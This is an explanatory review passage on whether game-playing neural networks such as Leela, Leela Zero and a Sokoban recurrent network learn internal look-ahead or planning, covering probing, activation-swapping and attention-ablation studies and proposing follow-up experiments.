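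Leela plays these matches with tree search, which can correct many of its network's mistakes. It also used search in a test by Pleiss and colleagues, who gave it two seconds per position. Its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across their three kinds of position, far less than the language models lost on random boards. It made no illegal moves because its program considers only legal ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well Leela's policy network plays ordinary chess and Chess960 without search. Such a comparison would show how much of the network's skill carries over.

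### A new goal

In Horde, the network came last. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 76 as Black, but their table of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours, which also matches its overall score of 15 per cent.)

The network did better as Black, with the ordinary pieces and a new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the ordinary goal. They find this notable, but Black's advantage in Horde is enough to explain it, since Black also won 61 per cent of the games between versions of Fairy-Stockfish. The network's wins as Black also don't show that it understood the new goal, because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

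The network's input showed a board without a white king but didn't include Black's new goal, so even a network with reusable search could have failed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because it looks for checkmate and White has no king. Fairy-Stockfish can play it because programmers coded the variant's rules, including the new way of winning.

AlphaZero has played chess at a high level under changed rules, but only after new training. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine variants of chess. One prohibits castling, another lets players capture their own pieces, and a third counts stalemate (when a player has no legal move but isn't in check) as a win instead of a draw. The stalemate rule changes the goal slightly by adding a second way to win.

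For each variant, the researchers trained a network from random weights for a million steps of self-play learning, using the same settings throughout. The programs used the new moves in a large share of their games, often several times per game. The researchers had no established players of these variants to measure the programs against, so they relied partly on Kramnik's judgement of the games. They thought it reasonable to assume that the programs were about equally strong.

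AlphaZero's training method and tree search therefore work under many sets of rules. Tomašev and colleagues never moved a trained network from one variant to another, so their results don't show whether its skill would carry over. They could have taken a network trained on ordinary chess, trained it further on the variant where stalemate wins, and measured how much less training it needed than a new network. Even a large reduction would be hard to interpret, because most rules of thumb for ordinary chess would still be useful in that variant. The experiment would be more informative with a goal that makes many of them harmful, such as losing all one's pieces.

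## Is there look-ahead inside the network, and does it decide the move?

The tests so far use only a network's moves, so they can't show whether the network failed to look ahead, misjudged the position it reached, or found the right line but output a different move. To tell these cases apart, researchers have measured what happens inside the network before it outputs a move. Most of this work studies the policy network of the chess program Leela, run without tree search.

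### Three methods on one puzzle

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their methods with a puzzle that has only one winning move. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the checkmate is the third.

The network is a 15-layer transformer that holds 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer. At the end, it scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves might also be stored in the activations of the squares those moves involve. If the network looks ahead in this puzzle, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

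The first method swaps activations between two positions. The researchers altered the puzzle slightly on h6, so that the knight move was no longer good, and recorded the network's activations. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with the recorded ones. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the network's choice depended on the information on that square. The swap had its largest effect on h6 in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. The consequences of the change therefore reached the checkmating square, h4, before the knight's square, g6.

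The second method cuts a link between two squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from square to square. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of sending and receiving squares. In one head of layer 12, the weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square is often large, and in 29.8 per cent of puzzles it is the largest of all. In the example, this is the link from h4 to g6. The researchers set only that weight to zero.

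The third method trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict the future move from the activations. Given g6, the probe scores every square as a landing square for the third move, and a second step predicts where the piece comes from. A probe can show that the activations contain the move but not that the network uses it, so the other two methods are needed.

### What the methods found in Leela

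Jenner and colleagues applied these methods to about 22,500 puzzles. They measured effects in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, swapping the activations of the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Swapping those of the most sensitive unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. Cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

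The probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

Another experiment went beyond the third move. Many of the network's 360 attention heads link squares in the way a particular piece moves, and the researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In longer puzzles, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would land there. If a rook would land there, for example, they cut the links out of that square in the rook heads. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Cutting the heads for other pieces had little effect.

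These results come from a narrow set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed any in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. Only 2.5 per cent of the puzzles remained. The 92 per cent is therefore the probe's accuracy on hard, forcing puzzles that Leela solves, and does not measure how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

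The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the unfiltered ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece there. When the two squares differ, most of the effects are weaker, and the special link in layer 12 matters less than the head's other links combined.

The network seems to have learned a short calculation that it can apply in many places, at least when the position contains a familiar kind of tactic. A rule of thumb could explain part of the evidence. For example, if a network had learned to favour a knight sacrifice on g6 whenever a rook can reach the h-file, the square h4 would affect the knight move without any calculation of what happens after the capture. But the same link carries information between different pairs of squares in thousands of puzzles, and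 the experiment with the piece heads shows that the network uses what the particular piece could do from its future square. Unrelated rules are unlikely to behave so uniformly.

### Seven moves, but not in every pattern

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Accuracy fell for moves further ahead. A probe for the seventh move's landing square did poorly, though still better than one trained on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of how far ahead the network can look.

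The results depended heavily on which moves shared a landing square:

- The effect of the player's next move was strong if the opponent had just captured the piece that moved and the next move landed elsewhere.
- It was moderate if all three moves landed on different squares.
- It was weak if the player's next move captured the piece that had just replied.

The ordering was the same whether the pattern occurred at moves one to three or at moves three to five. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths, as one would expect of a procedure. But a general search procedure should also work about equally well in all three patterns, and this mechanism doesn't. Different attention heads also mattered in different cases. The head that Jenner and colleagues had studied was most important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more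 in longer lines without checkmate.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Swapping activations on the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that the network represents both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them. The move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves will tend to raise the other's probability. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

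### Solutions that disappear

Both studies relied mainly on puzzles that Leela solves, while Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles it gets wrong. They obtained a playable policy for every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and letting the policy output choose a move from what was left. In a tournament, the ratings of these policies rose from 609 after the first layer (layer 0) to 993 after layer 5, then improved little, reaching 1117 after layer 11. They then rose to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268 for the complete network.

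In some puzzles, the winning move ranks first in the network's middle layers but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next turn. Any other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
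| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| The other three queen captures | 52.3% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 0.6% |
| Queen back to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen back to d7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The high figure after the first layer can't come from looking ahead, since the network gives 98 per cent to the four queen captures together and seems to favour captures in general. By layer 12 it has almost ruled out the other three and kept the one that wins, which is harder to explain without some calculation. The last two layers then replace the winning move with a retreat.

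A move could rank first at some layer by luck, because each puzzle gives it many chances to do so. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and compared them with 23,601 solved ones. They also required the complete network to find the rest of the winning line when given the first moves.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the solution at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
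| Median probability of the solution in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Average winning chance, judged before the solution | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average winning chance, judged after the solution | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Weight on the solution in the training target | 93.1% | 95.3% |

Signs of look-ahead remained in the forgotten puzzles but were somewhat weaker. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if swapping the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of swaps on random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 testable puzzles.

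Further experiments tested how often the solution depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in layer 12 removed that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, and also cutting a second link that partly backs it up raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. Cutting the strongest unrelated link in each of the two heads removed the move from first place in only 7.5 per cent. The experiments therefore found dependence on look-ahead in fewer than half of these puzzles, but the figures are minimum estimates because the network may use other paths too.

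### What replaces the winning move?

Of the solutions to the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and more than three-quarters start with a check. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead.

To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change king safety and threats in ordinary positions, as measured by an old version of Stockfish. The early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

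They then changed the activations directly. They used ordinary positions to find the direction of change that would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations the opposite way at layer 13 made the network choose the right first move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the strength of the push using a different set of puzzles. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

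With the same push, the network solved 519 more of the 10,000 general puzzles used to choose the setting, but lost 129 that it had previously solved. The gains included 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so about 240 of the 519 gains came from puzzles with no earlier solution to recover. Bolder play is often right in puzzles, whether or not the network has calculated the line. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe moves suppresses winning ones, but it doesn't prove that each recovered move came from look-ahead.

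Leela's policy learns to match a tree search, and in the forgotten puzzles that search almost always favours the solution over the quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every one of these puzzles. On average it put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the solution, and the solution was its most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. These positions most likely never came up in training. If they had, the network would have been trained towards the solutions.

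### Why would training keep such a preference?

The last layer helps far more often than it hurts. It adds about 600 rating points to the previous layer's policy. Even on these two sets of difficult puzzles, the final output picks the right first move in 23,601 puzzles, compared with about 21,900 for the policy at layer 13. Removing the last layer would therefore make the network worse, although it would bring back many brilliant moves.

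A hypothetical example shows how training could produce this. Suppose the middle layers favour a sacrifice in 1,000 training positions, but it works in only 100. A last layer that lowers the score of every sacrifice would correct the move in 900 positions and spoil it in 100. Lowering the score of only the unsound sacrifices would be better, but it requires a more reliable calculation of what follows, and the training games may contain too few sound sacrifices for the network to learn the difference. In that case, the network would keep the general heuristic and reject sacrifices even in the rare positions where they work.

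These results fit the mixed view, in which look-ahead and rules of thumb compete in one network. They also suggest that the look-ahead is not very reliable. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and in about half of those the player needs only two turns. A program that searched those lines properly would find the checkmate, so a safer move would offer no advantage.

The value network's estimates give another reason for doubt. They usually show that the player is winning after the solution is played, but before it the average winning chance is only 21.6 per cent. In the puzzle above, the estimate rises from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent when Black makes the capture. So the look-ahead raises the probability of the winning move, but the value estimate doesn't reflect that the position is won. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the policy, because the value network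 learns to predict results under Leela's own play, and a player who is likely to miss the win has a lower chance of winning. This explains the numbers well, but if the network had reliably found a forced checkmate, its estimate would not need to allow for missing it.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one. They haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety, and Stockfish's measures may not match the features the network uses. They think similar conflicts could arise in language models that write out their reasoning. They also think training would rarely correct these conflicts, because a model trained on its own successful answers learns nothing from a solution it never writes.

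### Ladders in Go

A ladder in Go is a long forced chase, which makes it a natural test of look-ahead. The chase zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge and the defender's group dies, unless the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the right place along the path. Reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves, as the forum user xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders*.

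KataGo receives the outcome of ladders as an input, so Haoxing Du studied Leela Zero, which receives only the current and recent positions and the player to move. Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) reports that a very small part of the network determines whether it detects a ladder breaker. One of the network's 256 channels is overwhelmingly important, and the signal appears there about as early as it can, given how slowly a convolutional network passes information across the board.

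That makes a move-by-move simulation unlikely. A ladder advances one point diagonally every four moves, so a 60-move chase covers about 15 diagonal steps, and each convolutional layer can pass information one diagonal step. The network could therefore learn to check the diagonal path for stones in roughly 15 layers, without representing any of the 60 moves. This method would work for ladders in general, but not for anything else. A network with many such methods could appear to look very far ahead in some positions and miss a three-move capture in others.

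In a comment on Du's post, KataGo's developer, David Wu, doubts that these networks learn a correct general method for counting liberties, citing positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. He adds that strong players care less about the number of liberties than about how many moves a capture would actually take, which depends on the surrounding stones. Training a network to play well therefore does little to teach it the simple count.

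### Planning in Sokoban

The most extensive evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network with only 1.29 million parameters, trained on 900,000 levels. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each step, and carries its activations over to the next step.

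The researchers trained a probe on the network's activations to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square. It predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the activations showed that the network used the plan the probe read. When the researchers changed them so that the probe gave a different direction, the network pushed the box that way in 49 per cent of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a trial as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck.

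The plan also improved with time. Letting the network run for six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, with the largest gains on levels with long solutions. Without the extra steps, it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, apparently because it had learned to delay pushes it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it circled than at other times.

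It is less clear whether this counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, estimating how good each is and choosing the best. They sometimes saw the network revise a plan, but found no sign that it held competing plans at once or assigned values to them. They conclude, with low confidence, that it refines a single plan by heuristics. Thomas Bush and colleagues had independently found a plan inside the same kind of network, using simpler levels. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), they thought the network searched forwards and backwards at the same time, because of how the plan appeared to form. That paper traces the plan to individual channels, many of which represent the tendency to move in a particular direction.

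The Sokoban network's planning mechanism also worked on levels larger than any in its training. All the training levels measured 10 by 10 squares including the outer walls, and the network's last layers can't accept any other size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next action from the rest of the network. The modified network solved significantly larger levels, including one of 13 by 17 squares. These levels still had the same rules, goal and small arrangements of walls and boxes as the training levels.

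Several differences from Leela could explain why the Sokoban network's planning extends further. That network can keep working on a plan from one step to the next, whereas Leela's policy network has to finish in a single pass. The Sokoban network also had no tree search to plan for it. Hubinger and colleagues expected both conditions to favour learned search. A convolutional network also applies the same weights to every square, so a larger board is easier for it to handle than a changed rule.

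### Tests on unfamiliar positions

None of these studies tests internal look-ahead on fortresses, Chess960 positions or rings of stones. The three studies of Leela used puzzles from ordinary games, and Cruz suggests future work on positions outside the training data and on changed rules. Du asks in a post whether a mechanism for counting liberties could explain the cyclic attack, but doesn't answer the question. Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo for the effect of a ring, but they compared its evaluations and didn't look for future moves.

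Chess960 would be the easiest place to start. Researchers could collect forced wins from early in Chess960 games, while the pieces are still in unusual places, and pair each with an ordinary puzzle of the same length and the same pattern of landing squares. The patterns should match because Cruz found large differences between them. The positions should come after both sides have lost the right to castle, and the network should have had no Chess960 games in its training. The researchers should also keep the puzzles the network fails, since keeping only the solved ones would hide the failures they want to study.

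Researchers could then train a probe on the ordinary puzzles and apply it unchanged to the Chess960 ones. If the probe still predicted the third move, and cutting the link in layer 12 still had an effect, the look-ahead would have carried over. If both signs remained but the network chose worse moves, the likelier cause would be its evaluations or its tendency toward safe play. If the signs weakened, the look-ahead would depend on familiar formations.

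Ring positions need a different experiment because KataGo's convolutional network has no attention links to cut, but researchers can still swap activations and train probes. They could train a probe to predict the next few moves when a large, ordinary group is about to die, then apply it to the positions in which KataGo missed a capture three moves away. For the swaps, they could use pairs of positions in which one or two stones complete or break the ring. If the probe found the capture in both positions of a pair, the network would have represented the capture but given it too little weight, as Leela does in forgotten puzzles. That seems unlikely, because a few dozen visits are enough to repair most forgotten puzzles, while the ring positions needed at least tens of thousands. Wu recommends studying how the network counts eyes instead of liberties. He believes it makes the same mistake with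 both, but a miscount of eyes should produce a much clearer error because a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive.

Fortresses are the hardest case because they have no winning line for a probe to detect. Researchers could instead take a fortress that Leela's value network correctly judges as a draw and cut the network's links along the routes the attacking pieces would need to break in. If the estimate changed, the network would be relying on some calculation of the attacker's attempts. If the estimate stayed at a draw and changed only when researchers altered the activations of the locked pawns, the network would be recognising the structure, and its correct answer would depend little on looking ahead.
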